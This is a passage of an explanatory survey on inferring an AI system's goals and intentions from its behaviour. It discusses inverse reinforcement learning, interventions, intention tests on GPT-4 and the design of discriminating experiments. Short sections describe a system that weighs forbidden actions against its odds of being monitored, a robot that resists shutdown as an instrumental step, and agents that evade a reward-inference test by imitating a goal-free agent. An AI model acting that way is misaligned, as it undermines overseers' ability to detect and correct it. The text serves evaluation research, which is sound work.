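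Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People constantly attribute preferences and mistakes to one another, and often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, they must share assumptions, such as the principle of charity, that they did not learn from observing behaviour alone. What people say about themselves is also behaviour, so interpreting it requires such assumptions too. For example, a planner that follows a fixed rule can produce the sentence "I would exercise more if I were less lazy". The sentence is evidence of a preference and a failure to act on it only for an observer who assumes that people usually mean such things.

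Knowing how developers trained an AI system can justify some assumptions, but a good training score is not enough to show what the system wants. Training that rewards behaviour cannot by itself favour a system that wants a high score over one that wants a low score but chooses the actions that serve that goal worst, because the two behave identically. An observer needs some other reason to reject the second description, such as knowledge of the kinds of internal process that training tends to produce.

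The internal process can also be evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds two kings, and the shared cards give her a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which would happen in 1 of 990 random deals, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls the bet. She may want the money and have estimated from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. These goals are opposites, but both lead her to call.

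If Alice ran on a readable program, an observer could check whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, or estimates it from Bob's manner and calls when it is below one half. But the observer would need to know what the program's variables stand for. A variable called "chance of winning" might represent something else, and a brain or a neural network doesn't come with labels.

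### The same choices from different beliefs

In the poker example, the observer has to infer Alice's belief together with her goal. The same problem arises even when the agent reasons without mistakes. Suppose two robots must each choose between a job that is useful only if it rains and one that is useful only if it stays dry. The first robot thinks rain is 80% likely and cares equally about the two outcomes, so it weights them 0.8 and 0.2, or 4 to 1. The second thinks rain is 50% likely but cares four times as much about what happens in the rain. Its weights are 0.5 × 4 and 0.5 × 1, which is also 4 to 1.

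If the rain job has a benefit of 3 and the dry job a benefit of 10, both robots take the rain job, with expected values of 2.4 against 2 for the first and 6 against 5 for the second. If the rain job's benefit falls to 2, both switch. The second robot's expected values are always 2.5 times the first's, so no set of such jobs can separate them. In general, if an agent has probabilities *p*(*s*) and utilities *u*(*x*, *s*) for receiving *x* in state *s*, an agent with any other non-zero probabilities *q*(*s*) makes the same choices when its utilities are

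*v*(*x*, *s*) = *p*(*s*)*u*(*x*, *s*)/*q*(*s*).

New evidence may not help either. Suppose both robots see dark clouds, and both think dark clouds are twice as likely before rain as before dry weather. The odds of rain double for each robot, so both now use weights of 8 to 1.

Economists call this the problem of state-dependent utility. In 1954, Leonard Savage showed how to derive an agent's probabilities and utilities from its choices among acts. His theory gives a unique probability by assuming that a prize is worth the same in every state of the world. For the second robot, it gives 80%, because that robot makes the same choices as the first. Savage's assumption is often false. Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, give the examples of insurance for life, health and heirlooms, where money cannot replace the loss. They report that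 the economist Kenneth Arrow thought observation could not uniquely separate tastes from beliefs in such cases.

Karni and Schmeidler add a second kind of preference, over lotteries that fix the probability of each state as well as the prizes. They describe a football fan deciding whether to watch a match in an open stadium or on television. The fan can know in advance what to do if the forecast gives a 15% chance of rain, and this choice doesn't depend on the fan's own opinion about the weather. An axiom then requires the two kinds of preference to agree whenever the options differ in only one state. The lotteries reveal the utilities, and dividing the original weights by these utilities gives the probabilities. If the lotteries show that a robot cares equally about rain and dry weather, weights of 4 to 1 mean it thinks rain is 80% likely. If they show that it cares four times as much about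 rain, the same weights mean it thinks rain is 50% likely. The result is unique as long as the agent cares about something in every state.

Whether the answer is unique depends on the details of the second preference. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) used preferences under a hypothetical probability distribution. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) points out that this distribution is chosen arbitrarily, so the method does not guarantee a unique answer, whereas a developed version of Karni and Schmeidler's method does.

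The same reasoning applies to a system that might be monitored. Suppose a forbidden action gains a system 2 points if nobody is monitoring it. One system thinks monitoring is 80% likely and would lose 1 point if caught. Another thinks it is 50% likely and would lose 4. The first expects to gain 0.4 points and lose 0.8, and the second expects to gain 1 and lose 2, so both refrain. If the developers convince both systems that they monitor exactly half of all sessions, the first system takes the action and the second still refrains. The test requires the systems to believe the stated probability, and a system that suspects a trick may not.

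Some of the comparisons Karni and Schmeidler need are also hard to set up. To rank sitting in the stadium in the rain against sitting at home in sunshine, the fan has to imagine choosing the weather. They reply that people sometimes do choose between probabilities. A traveller who cancels a flight in bad weather and goes by land changes the probability of dying early, and so reveals a preference about it. By the same logic, an AI system that acts to make monitoring less likely gives evidence about how much monitoring matters to it. Its behaviour under a fixed chance of monitoring cannot provide this evidence.

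### When the assumed model is slightly wrong

No assumption about how an agent chooses will be exactly right, so it matters how far real behaviour can depart from the model before the inferred reward is wrong. Skalse and Abate define when a model is robust to such a departure. The observer assumes a model *f* that turns rewards into policies, but the agent uses *g*. If the true reward is *R*\*, the observer sees the policy *g*(*R*\*) and infers a reward *R*′ with *f*(*R*′) = *g*(*R*\*). The model is robust to this error if every such *R*′ is equivalent to *R*\*, for example in having the same optimal policies. They also require that *f* can explain every policy that *g* produces, and that the inferred reward would be equivalent to the true one if the agent did use *f*.

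By this standard, the model of a perfectly optimal agent is robust to no misspecification, according to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Suppose the robot goes to the dock by accident 1% of the time. Under this model, an agent takes only actions that are tied for best, so the observer has to conclude that the dock is as good as the shelf. The Boltzmann-rational model is much more robust. An observer using it gives the highest value to the action the agent takes most often. If that action really is the best, the inferred reward has the right optimal policies even when the other probabilities do not fit the formula. A bias that makes a worse action the most frequent would still mislead the observer. The entropy-regularised model's robustness lies between the two.

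None of the three is robust to a wrong discount factor. Suppose an optimal agent with a discount factor of 0.98 takes 1 point now instead of a 50-point prize 200 steps away, because the discounted prize is worth only 0.88 to it. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.99 concludes that the prize is worth less than 7.5 points before discounting. Later, the same prize is 50 steps away and the alternative is 10 points now. The agent goes for the prize, which is now worth 18.2 to it, but the observer thinks it is worth at most 4.5 to the agent and predicts that the agent will take the 10 points.

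In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between the inferred and true rewards instead of asking only whether they are equivalent. They conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. They also study small changes to the observed policy, which can matter when an agent is almost indifferent. In a single choice with λ = 1, a robot that values the shelf 0.002 points above the dock picks the shelf 50.05% of the time. With the opposite preference, it picks the shelf 49.95% of the time. An error of 0.1 percentage points in the record is enough to reverse the inferred goal, which would matter if the robot later became more decisive.

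These are worst-case results, and experience with particular methods is less bleak. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), in which wrong models of behaviour caused large errors in the inferred reward, but better models reduced them. They also cite Freedman and colleagues (2020), who studied observers who were wrong about which options an agent had, and found that the consequences were catastrophic in some cases. For example, an observer who doesn't realise that a box is out of a robot's reach will think the robot dislikes the box.

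The three models also fail if the observer is wrong about the transition probabilities (how likely each action is to lead to each state). *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues that the result should extend to new models too, because the proof assumes very little about how the agent computes its policy. An agent plans with the transition probabilities it believes in, so if those are false, even an observer who knows the environment perfectly makes this error by assuming the agent uses the true ones.

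Suppose a robot can go to a lower shelf worth 5 points or up a ramp to a shelf worth 10. It believes that one trip in a thousand up the ramp ends in a fall, which it counts as a loss of 10,000 points. The ramp's expected value is therefore just under zero, so the robot always goes to the lower shelf. An observer knows that the ramp is safe, assumes that the robot knows it too, and concludes that the robot values the upper shelf at less than 5 points. Once the robot learns that the ramp is safe, it goes up every time.

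The belief was wrong by only one part in a thousand, but the example depends on a very large loss. If every outcome were worth between −100 and 100 points, an error of that size could change the expected value of a single trip by at most 0.2 points. An observer with good reason to accept such limits on outcome values can tolerate slightly false beliefs in the agent. A later section gives bounds for agents whose beliefs are approximately correct.

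## How do changes to the situation reveal what an agent is after?

An observer who can change an agent's situation can ask whether the agent would still act if the result were going to happen anyway. Alice, for example, would not water her plants if they were going to grow anyway, so she waters them to make them grow. Ward and colleagues, who give this example, use the same reasoning to define intention. They say an agent intends a result of its action if some other action would serve it equally well, provided that action were guaranteed to produce the same result.

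Such a guarantee is an intervention, meaning a deliberate change to one part of the agent's situation that leaves the rest of the causal structure unchanged. Suppose the insurance money is worth 100 points to Bob, whose garage fire also destroyed Alice's car, and the trouble of starting a fire subtracts 10. The fire is then worth 90 to him, and leaving the garage alone is worth 0. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, leaving the garage alone would be worth 100 and Bob would do better not to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, leaving the garage alone would still be worth 0 and he would still start the fire, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

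The likelihood of an outcome does not determine whether an agent intended it. Ward and colleagues describe a robot surgeon that operates on a patient who will certainly die without surgery and will probably die with it. If the patient dies, the robot did not intend the death, because a guarantee of death without surgery gives it no reason to withhold the surgery. If the patient survives, the robot did intend that, even though survival was unlikely.

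Lawyers call this direct intent, which covers only outcomes the agent wants, as ends or as means. Indirect intent also covers the almost certain side effects of what the agent wants, such as the deaths of passengers when someone blows up a plane to collect the insurance on it. The definition leaves out these side effects, so an AI system could knowingly cause serious harm without intending it in this sense. A safety investigation would have to look for such side effects separately.

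### Steps towards a goal

The definition does cover the steps an agent takes towards its goal. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, a robot fetching coffee must get beans, run the espresso machine and stop anyone from switching it off before the coffee is ready. Suppose the coffee is worth 10 points and each task takes away 1, so the whole plan is worth 7. If the beans were going to arrive anyway, the robot could skip getting them and score 8. If nobody could switch it off, it could skip resisting and also score 8. The robot therefore intends to have the beans and to stay switched on, though it values neither for its own sake.

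An observer who finds that a system intends to stay switched on has learnt that staying on serves its goals, but not what those goals are. A robot that fetches coffee and one that values its own survival would both pass the test for this intention. To tell them apart, the observer also has to guarantee that the coffee will arrive even if the robot is switched off, because only the coffee-fetching robot would then stop caring whether it stayed on.

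### Several reasons at once

Sometimes guaranteeing a single outcome is not enough to change an agent's decision. Ward and colleagues imagine that Alice donates to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction. She would not donate for any one of these reasons alone. Donating also signs her up for a newsletter, which she does not care about.

Suppose each benefit is worth 4 points to her and the donation costs her 5. Donating is then worth 12 − 5 = 7. The table shows what keeping the money would be worth if she got some of the same results anyway.

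| Results Alice gets without donating | Value of keeping the money | As good as donating? |
|---|---|---|
| Help for people | 4 | No |
| Help for people, newsletter | 4 | No |
| Help for people, friends' good opinion | 8 | Yes |
| Help for people, friends' good opinion, newsletter | 8 | Yes |

Testing outcomes one at a time would suggest that Alice intends none of them. Ward and colleagues therefore count an outcome as intended if it belongs to a set of outcomes that together make the alternative just as good. On its own, this rule is too broad. The last row of the table meets the condition, so Alice would count as intending to get the newsletter, along with any other outcome added to the set.

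They therefore require the set to be minimal, so that no smaller subset would be enough. The set in the last row fails because it would still be enough without the newsletter. The set in the row above passes because neither member is enough alone. Any two of the three benefits form a minimal set, so Alice intends each benefit, and no minimal set contains the newsletter.

The same requirement applies to the circumstances in which an outcome occurs. Ward and colleagues describe an algorithm that recommends videos and gains utility whenever the user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which counts as watching no matter what the algorithm shows. Under their definition, the algorithm doesn't intend the user to watch on these occasions, because its choice makes no difference, but it does on others. Under an earlier definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, it also intends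 the user to watch while asleep if a sleeping user is the best possible outcome for the algorithm.

In symbols, let π be the policy the agent follows and π̂ an alternative. The central condition is

*U*(π) ≤ *U*ᵧ(π̂).

Here *U*(π) is the utility the agent expects from its own policy π, and *U*ᵧ(π̂) is the utility it would expect from the alternative policy π̂ if the outcomes in a set *Y* stayed as π would have made them. Both are calculated from the agent's own beliefs about cause and effect, so an agent can intend only what it believes it can influence. This is why Louis did not intend to kill his uncle when he ran over a pedestrian without realising it was his uncle.

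### From reasons to behaviour

An observer cannot check this condition directly because the agent's utilities and beliefs are hidden. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second, behavioural definition, in which an agent behaviourally intends a set of outcomes if fixing them changes its policy and the set is minimal. The observer needs to know how the agent would act under each intervention, but not what it values.

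Their Theorem 14 states that the two definitions agree if the agent is robustly optimal, meaning it maximises expected utility under every intervention. The agent must also choose one policy over another only for a strict gain in utility.

To prove one direction, suppose the agent switches from π to π̂ once the outcome is fixed. Fixing the outcome to what π would have produced does not change the value of π, so an optimal agent switches only if π̂ is now at least as good, which is the condition for intention. To prove the converse, suppose the agent intends the outcome, so π̂ is at least as good once the outcome is fixed. If π̂ is better, an optimal agent must switch. If the two are equally good, optimality allows either choice, but the second condition requires the agent to give up π because π no longer offers a strict gain.

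The box robot shows what goes wrong without the second condition. Suppose it wants a red box, and the observer paints the blue box red. Both boxes now satisfy it equally, so it might keep taking the original box, and the observer would wrongly conclude that colour was not the reason. The observer could break the tie by fitting the original box with a lid that takes a moment to remove. A robot that cared only about colour and saving time would then switch to the repainted box.

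Without the first condition, the test can miss a real intention or find one that doesn't exist. A robot that wants red but fails to notice the new paint will not switch, so the observer misses its intention. A robot with no goal might take a different box whenever the light changes, and fresh paint could alter the reflections enough to trigger this. The observer would then wrongly conclude that the robot intended to get a red box. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that under the behavioural definition, any system that adapts can be said to have intentions. They consider the definition more appropriate the better the system can be modelled as a rational agent.

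Behaviour alone cannot establish that the first condition holds. As the previous section explained, a planner that ignores its reward can reproduce any behaviour, including the way a rational agent responds to interventions. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming the agent is optimal. Under that assumption, interventions help the observer learn what the agent wants without knowing its reward function in advance.

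### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a two-dimensional video game in which the player must avoid enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. The player starts at the left end of each level, and the coin is normally at the right end. Langosco and colleagues (2022), whose experiments Ward and colleagues discuss, trained an agent on such levels and then moved the coin. The agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system that behaved correctly in training competently pursues a wrong goal in new conditions.

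Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural test to a case where the experimenters placed the coin directly in front of the agent. The agent was then practically guaranteed to get the coin, but it still headed for the end of the level. They conclude that it had not been going there to get the coin. A second agent, trained on levels with coins in many places, no longer went to the end when a coin was right in front of it. Its policy changed once it could get the coin without the journey, so by the behavioural definition it did intend to get the coin.

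Strictly, the experiment with the first agent shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself, and even this assumes that the agent could recognise a coin in an unfamiliar place. The coin might still be one of several joint reasons, just as Alice would still donate if one of the benefits were guaranteed. A full test would therefore also fix the coin together with other outcomes. Ward and colleagues consider it infeasible to check every minimal set, and the next section discusses how many tests are needed.

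### Language models

Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, an older OpenAI language model. They compared its replies to a prompt describing a situation with its replies to the same prompt plus a sentence that fixed an outcome. Because almost any change to a prompt alters a model's wording, they counted a reply as different only if its meaning changed.

In one demonstration, a user who feared a heart attack asked GPT-4 about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin for anyone not allergic to it. Ward and colleagues take this change as evidence that GPT-4 intended its first reply to make the user seek medical help.

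In another example, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana", and it answered a question about breakfast with hints about a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but not if the user had mentioned an apple. The apple case is a control because it also adds a fruit to the prompt but does not achieve the goal. When they told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it tried to elicit "monkey" first and then "banana", as expected if eliciting "monkey" was an instrumental step. These are individual exchanges, so they do not show how reliably GPT-4 behaved this way.

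A fourth demonstration had a more doubtful result. GPT-4 translated a French text that contained dangerous technical instructions. When the user named what the text described and said they already knew how to do it, GPT-4 refused. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to acquire the dangerous knowledge, since it refused to translate when the user already had it.

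Ward and colleagues offer two readings. On the first, GPT-4 had not recognised what the text was about, much as Louis had not recognised his uncle. The added sentence corrected its beliefs, so the original translation did not show an intention to spread the knowledge. On the second, GPT-4 had understood the text from the start. Training had given it the goals of being helpful and harmless, and naming the subject changed how it weighed them. In that case, it may have intended to give the user that knowledge.

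On both readings, GPT-4 refused because the subject was named, not because of the guarantee that the user already has the knowledge. One could test this by naming the subject without giving the guarantee. If GPT-4 still refused, the guarantee would not be needed to explain the change. But this result would not decide between the two readings, which disagree about what GPT-4 had recognised in the original text.

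The difficulty is common with language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) contrasts them with animals, whose basic drives, such as feeding and fleeing, are fairly well known. An observer can therefore take an animal's goals as given and infer its beliefs from what it does. With a language model, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain. In a pure conversation, the model's actions are also not clearly separate from its words, so an observer cannot use one to check the other.

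Researchers have since built more controlled versions of these comparisons. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) tests frontier models while varying whether a questionable action is useful for the task, whether the model has permission, how clear the instructions are, how much is at stake and whether an honest route is available. If a model takes the action only when it is useful, usefulness is a more plausible explanation than a misunderstood instruction or a habit from training. The tests also vary monitoring, because models may behave differently when they recognise a test, a problem discussed in a later section. *Instrumental Choices* notes that showing an action serves one task does not establish that a model would take it in pursuit of other final goals.

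Such contrasts partly answer a criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which argues that many studies of AI "scheming" describe models as having beliefs and goals when the studies' findings do not justify this. Showing that a model performed an action does not show that it acted for a purpose.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a problem for the assumption of optimality. In a simple grid world, a model could act badly even when information relevant to the task remained available inside it. After the model reasoned in writing, its actions matched its beliefs more closely, although the beliefs that researchers could decode from it became less precise. Editing the written reasoning strongly redirected the model's choices, while editing an internal representation that predicted the model's decisiveness had much less effect. A model that does not respond to a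 guarantee may therefore have registered it but failed to use it. An observer who assumed optimality would conclude that the model had not intended the outcome.

### Degrees of intention

The behavioural test gives a yes-or-no answer for each outcome. Other researchers have proposed numerical scores, which work better for imperfect agents but measure different things.

*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes a Functional Intentionality Test that measures how much a system behaves like an intentional actor in general. Evaluators score the system from 0 to 4 on five qualities: purpose, foresight, volition (starting actions without being prompted), commitment over time and coherence. The average determines a level from 0 to 4, which is meant to guide how much oversight the system gets. In a hypothetical example, a system that drafts and revises contracts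 averages about 3.0, which puts it at level 3.

The average can hide important differences that the individual scores would reveal. A system with no foresight and full marks for everything else would score 3.2 and also reach level 3. The test is also not designed to find a particular hidden goal, since a loyal assistant and one with a secret aim could both be purposeful, far-sighted and persistent. Chiappetta and Mahari call it a proposal rather than a validated benchmark, and warn that raters may disagree and that systems might imitate the relevant behaviour during evaluation. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes the test in a collection of criteria for agents.

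A score for a specific outcome comes from Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*. They use probabilistic model checking, in which software calculates exact probabilities from a mathematical model of the agent and its surroundings. Their intention quotient is

ρ = (*P*π − *P*min)/(*P*max − *P*min),

where *P*π is the probability that the agent's policy leads to the outcome, and *P*min and *P*max are the lowest and highest probabilities that any reasonable policy could achieve. If a car's policy gives a 70% chance of a collision, and other policies could have made it anything from 10% to 90%, the quotient is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The denominator, 0.8 here, is the scope of agency. When it is small, the agent had little influence over the outcome, and the quotient is weak evidence.

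In their case study, a simulated car hits a pedestrian on a slippery road where a parked truck blocks its view. The quotient over the moments before the collision was 0.73, but the average scope of agency was 0.18, below the 0.5 that the researchers required. They therefore generated similar scenarios with different road conditions, visibility and pedestrian behaviour. Over 21 scenarios, including the original, the quotient rose to 0.84 and the scope of agency to 0.50, which they counted as evidence that the car was trying to hit the pedestrian. In a separate comparison of three driving policies, the one from the case study scored 0.86 and the other two scored 0.53 and 0.14. The result for the policy that scored 0.53 was still inconclusive after 100 scenarios.

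An agent can intend an outcome without reaching the maximum score. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) lists three reasons: the agent may have stopped training too early, be balancing several goals, or have trained in a slightly different environment. The threshold for calling behaviour intentional can also depend on what the judgement is for, just as criminal courts demand stronger proof than civil ones.

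But a high quotient does not show whether an outcome was a goal or a side effect. If burning down the garage was the surest way to destroy Alice's car, Bob's quotient for destroying the car is 1, the same as for getting the insurance money. Varying the weather or the car's position would not help if the fire still destroyed the car. The observer would need a situation in which Bob could get the money without destroying the car, or a guarantee like the one Ward and colleagues use. Cano Córdoba and colleagues claim only incomplete evidence of intention, partly because their method leaves out the agent's beliefs.

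MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better one can predict an agent by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it acts at random. For one decision with *k* options, their measure is

max over β of *E*[log πᵦ(*a*|*s*)] + log *k*.

Here πᵦ is the policy of an agent that pursues the goal with competence β, and *E* is the average over what the real agent does. For example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives an average log probability of −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options.

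A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure counts pursuing a goal and avoiding it as equally goal-directed. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could add a minus sign for agents that do worse than chance. They also prove that if everything an agent does to affect a final outcome passes through an intermediate outcome, the agent scores at least as high for that instrumental goal as for the final one. An agent with a goal for next week must therefore also appear goal-directed about tomorrow, so an observer may find early signs of a long-term goal without learning what the goal is.

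The score depends on which variables the observer considers. Any agent that acts predictably gets the maximum score for the goal of taking the actions it takes, so MacDermott and colleagues advise against applying the measure to a language model's own text. If the observer leaves out the variable the agent cares about, the score may be misleadingly low. In training, the box robot from the first section would get the same score, 0.69, for red, heavy, near and left.

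MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions might separate true goals from goals that predict behaviour only in familiar conditions. They cite *Discovering agents* (Kenton and colleagues, 2023), which defines an agent by how it responds to change. Under this definition, as worded in *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025), agents are systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. An ordinary thermostat fails this criterion because, if someone replaced its heater with a cooler, it would still switch the device on when the room was cold. The criterion gives only a yes or no answer, and a person must first label which variables represent mechanisms. MacDermott and colleagues left combining such interventions with their own measure to future work.

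## How are rival explanations excluded?

The box robot's picks in training fit four goals equally well (red, heavy, near and left), and no way of scoring the training record can separate them. To tell them apart, the observer has to put the robot in a situation where the four goals predict different picks. Ruling out a rival hypothesis by building and running a test that it fails can conveniently be called "constructive exclusion", though this is not an established term. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning speak of experiments or active learning, and software engineers have their own version, called conformance testing.

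The procedure has four steps:

1. List the candidate goals.
2. Find a situation in which at least two of them predict different behaviour.
3. Run it and record what the system does.
4. Strike out every candidate whose prediction was wrong, and go back to step 2.

It ends when one candidate remains, or when the observer cannot create any situation that separates those that are left.

To test the box robot, the observer needs only paint and weights. In test A, the red box is heavy, while the blue box is nearer the door and on the left. In test B, the red box is nearer the door, while the blue box is heavy and on the left.

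| Goal | Pick in test A | Pick in test B |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Red box | Red box |
| Heavy | Red box | Blue box |
| Near | Blue box | Red box |
| Left | Blue box | Blue box |

Each of the four goals leads to a different pair of choices, so two tests can distinguish between goals that ten thousand training trials could not. If a robot has one of these goals and makes no mistakes, taking the red box in test A and the blue box in test B shows that it is seeking heavy boxes.

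### How many tests it takes

A less careful observer might change only the colours, so that the blue box is heavy, near and on the left. If the robot then takes the red box, its goal is red. If it takes the blue box, the observer has ruled out red but still can't tell whether the robot is choosing by weight, distance or side.

If each test has two possible outcomes, *n* tests can produce 2ⁿ different sequences of results. To tell *N* candidates apart, an observer needs a different sequence for each, which takes at least log₂ *N* tests. For 1,000 candidates that is 10 tests, if each test splits the remaining candidates about evenly. If each test can rule out only one candidate, the worst case is *N* − 1, or 999 tests. Similarly, someone guessing a number between 1 and 1,000 does much better to start with "Is it above 500?" than with "Is it 500?"

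The worst case matters for goals that rarely affect behaviour. Consider a system that takes 40-bit inputs (five characters of plain text) and may have a hidden goal that shows on only one of the 2⁴⁰ possible inputs, about 1.1 trillion. The observer has to find that input or establish that there is no hidden goal. If a test could cover half the inputs at once, 41 tests would be enough. But each test shows only what the system does on one input, so the observer may need all 2⁴⁰ tests, which would take 35 years at a thousand per second. A million different inputs chosen at random would have less than a one in a million chance of including the right one.

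Candidate explanations can also form a continuous range. Amin and Singh describe an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square *x* and stays there. It may value only *x*, or it may also value another square, *y*, somewhat less. The experimenter adds walls so that *x* is 11 steps away and *y* only 4, and the agent now goes to *y*. This excludes the hypotheses that the agent places no value, or very little, on *y*. With a discount factor of 0.8, the agent must value *y* at least 0.8⁷ times as much as *x*, or about 21%.

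Experimenters can often choose only from a limited set of environments, such as mazes with different walls. Here, Amin and Singh propose an algorithm that always picks the environment that would exclude the most remaining rewards if the agent gave the least informative response. If the best possible strategy could guarantee to exclude 95% of the rewards with 10 experiments, the algorithm guarantees to exclude at least 94% with 46.

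Amin and Singh tried it in simulation on grids of 100 squares, where one square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With only one maze, the error on the worst-estimated square averaged more than 5 points, even for the best combination of maze and method. They found that choosing further mazes to exclude as many candidate rewards as possible was an effective way to recover the true one.

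### A binary search for the reward

Amin and colleagues show that very few tests can be enough if the observer has full control over them. As before, the agent maximises θ + *R*, the sum of its hidden reward and a known task reward, but now the observer chooses the tasks. Each state's hidden reward is between −1 and 1, and the observer can treat the hidden reward of any one state as 0 for reference.

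The environment is the same in every task. In each state other than the reference state, the agent can stay or move to the reference state, which it can never leave. The task reward in the reference state is always 0, so moving there brings no reward. Staying in state *s* gives a reward of θ(*s*) + *R*(*s*) at every step. If the agent stays, θ(*s*) is at least −*R*(*s*), and if it moves, θ(*s*) is at most −*R*(*s*). The observer therefore sets −*R*(*s*) to the midpoint of the range of values still possible for θ(*s*), so each task halves that range.

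If the true value is 0.3, the search goes as follows.

| Task | Task reward *R*(*s*) | θ(*s*) + *R*(*s*) | Agent's choice | Range still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | Stays | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.2 | Moves | 0 to 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.25 | 0.05 | Stays | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 4 | −0.375 | −0.075 | Moves | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 5 | −0.3125 | −0.0125 | Moves | 0.25 to 0.3125 |
| 6 | −0.28125 | 0.01875 | Stays | 0.28125 to 0.3125 |
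| 7 | −0.296875 | 0.003125 | Stays | 0.296875 to 0.3125 |

The midpoint of the last range is about 0.305, with an error of at most 0.0078. In general, the error after *n* tasks is at most 2⁻ⁿ, so reducing it to ε takes about log₂(1/ε) tasks.

The number of tasks needed does not depend on the number of states. The observer can give every state its own task reward, and the agent's policy contains a choice for every state, so a single task halves all the ranges at once. The number of choices to observe does grow, because the observer has to see what the agent does in each state. With a thousand states besides the reference, the seven tasks involve 7,000 choices.

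The environment must also let the agent's actions affect where it ends up. Otherwise, as Amin and colleagues point out, no task reward can reveal anything about the agent's intentions.

The theorem assumes that the agent adopts the task reward and sincerely maximises the sum. Suppose an agent with a true value of 0.3 gives the task reward only half its stated weight. It then stays whenever 0.3 + *R*(*s*)/2 is positive, and the search converges on 0.6. If it ignores the task reward, it stays every time and the search converges on 1. If it imitates an agent with no hidden goal, the search converges on 0 and none of its choices looks out of place. A later section discusses systems that behave differently when they recognise a test.

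In an earlier algorithm by Amin and Singh, the observer changes where the actions lead instead of assigning a task reward that the agent must adopt. The observer first pairs up the states and lets the agent choose between the two in each pair. Each experiment eliminates half the contenders for the best state, so with 1,024 states it takes 10 experiments to find the best and at most 10 more to find the worst. In every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. A binary search on the odds of the gamble gives each state's value on a scale from worst to best, provided the agent believes the odds.

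### When the agent makes mistakes

The last choice in the table depended on a difference of 0.003 points, so a slightly careless agent could easily get it wrong. A mistake early in the search causes a larger error, because the search never returns to a half it has discarded. If the agent moves by mistake in task 1, the observer discards every positive value, and the other six tasks bring the estimate close to 0.

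When mistakes are possible, one failed prediction is not enough to rule out a candidate. The observer has to compare the candidates' likelihoods, meaning how probable each one makes the results. Suppose the box robot takes the wrong box in one trial out of ten, and it takes the red box in both test A and test B. The likelihood is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 if its goal is red, 0.09 each for heavy and near, and 0.01 for left. If the observer considered the four goals equally probable before the tests, these are also their probabilities afterwards. Running both tests again with the same results raises the probability of red to 97.6%, and a third round raises it to 99.7%, but the probabilities of the other goals never reach zero.

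The number of trials needed to distinguish two possible goals depends on how much their predictions differ. If one goal predicts a certain choice 90% of the time and the other predicts it 10% of the time, it takes about three trials on average to reach odds of 100 to 1. If the predictions are 55% and 45%, it takes about 230. An observer therefore gains more from finding a situation where the predictions differ widely than from repeating one where they are nearly the same.

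Repeating a trial also helps only if the robot's mistakes are independent. A robot that mistakes a patch of rust for red paint will take the same rusty blue box every time, so a hundred trials with that box provide little more evidence than one. Using different boxes in each trial avoids this.

Repeating a test also assumes that the test doesn't change the system. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* describes a theorem by Edward Moore about machines that change when tested. In some of these machines, any two states can be told apart by an experiment, but no experiment can determine which state the machine started in.

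For example, suppose a device starts in state 1, 2 or 3 and has two buttons. Button X lights a lamp only in state 1, and button Y lights it only in state 3, but pressing either button puts the device in state 1. An observer who knew that the device started in state 1 or 2 could tell which by pressing X, and one who knew that it started in state 2 or 3 could tell which by pressing Y. An observer who knows only that it started in one of the three states may press X and see no light, which leaves 2 and 3 as possible starting states. Pressing Y can't then distinguish between them, because the device is now in state 1 either way.

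AI developers can often avoid this problem by running each test on a fresh copy of the system. That works only if the copy includes everything that affects behaviour, such as any memory the system keeps between sessions.

### Two environments instead of many

An entropy-regularised agent favours better actions without always taking them. Its policy in a single environment determines its reward function except for one free number per state. Cao and colleagues prove that if an observer knows the agent's policies in two sufficiently different environments, and the reward is the same in both, then at most one reward function fits, apart from an added constant.

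The robot with a dock and a shelf shows why. With a discount factor of 0.9, it goes to the shelf 73.1% of the time, whatever shaping potential Φ its reward includes at the dock. Now the observer lowers the discount factor to 0.5 by making an early switch-off likely. As before, this leaves 0.4Φ extra points for each step that ends at the dock, so the robot goes to the shelf with probability

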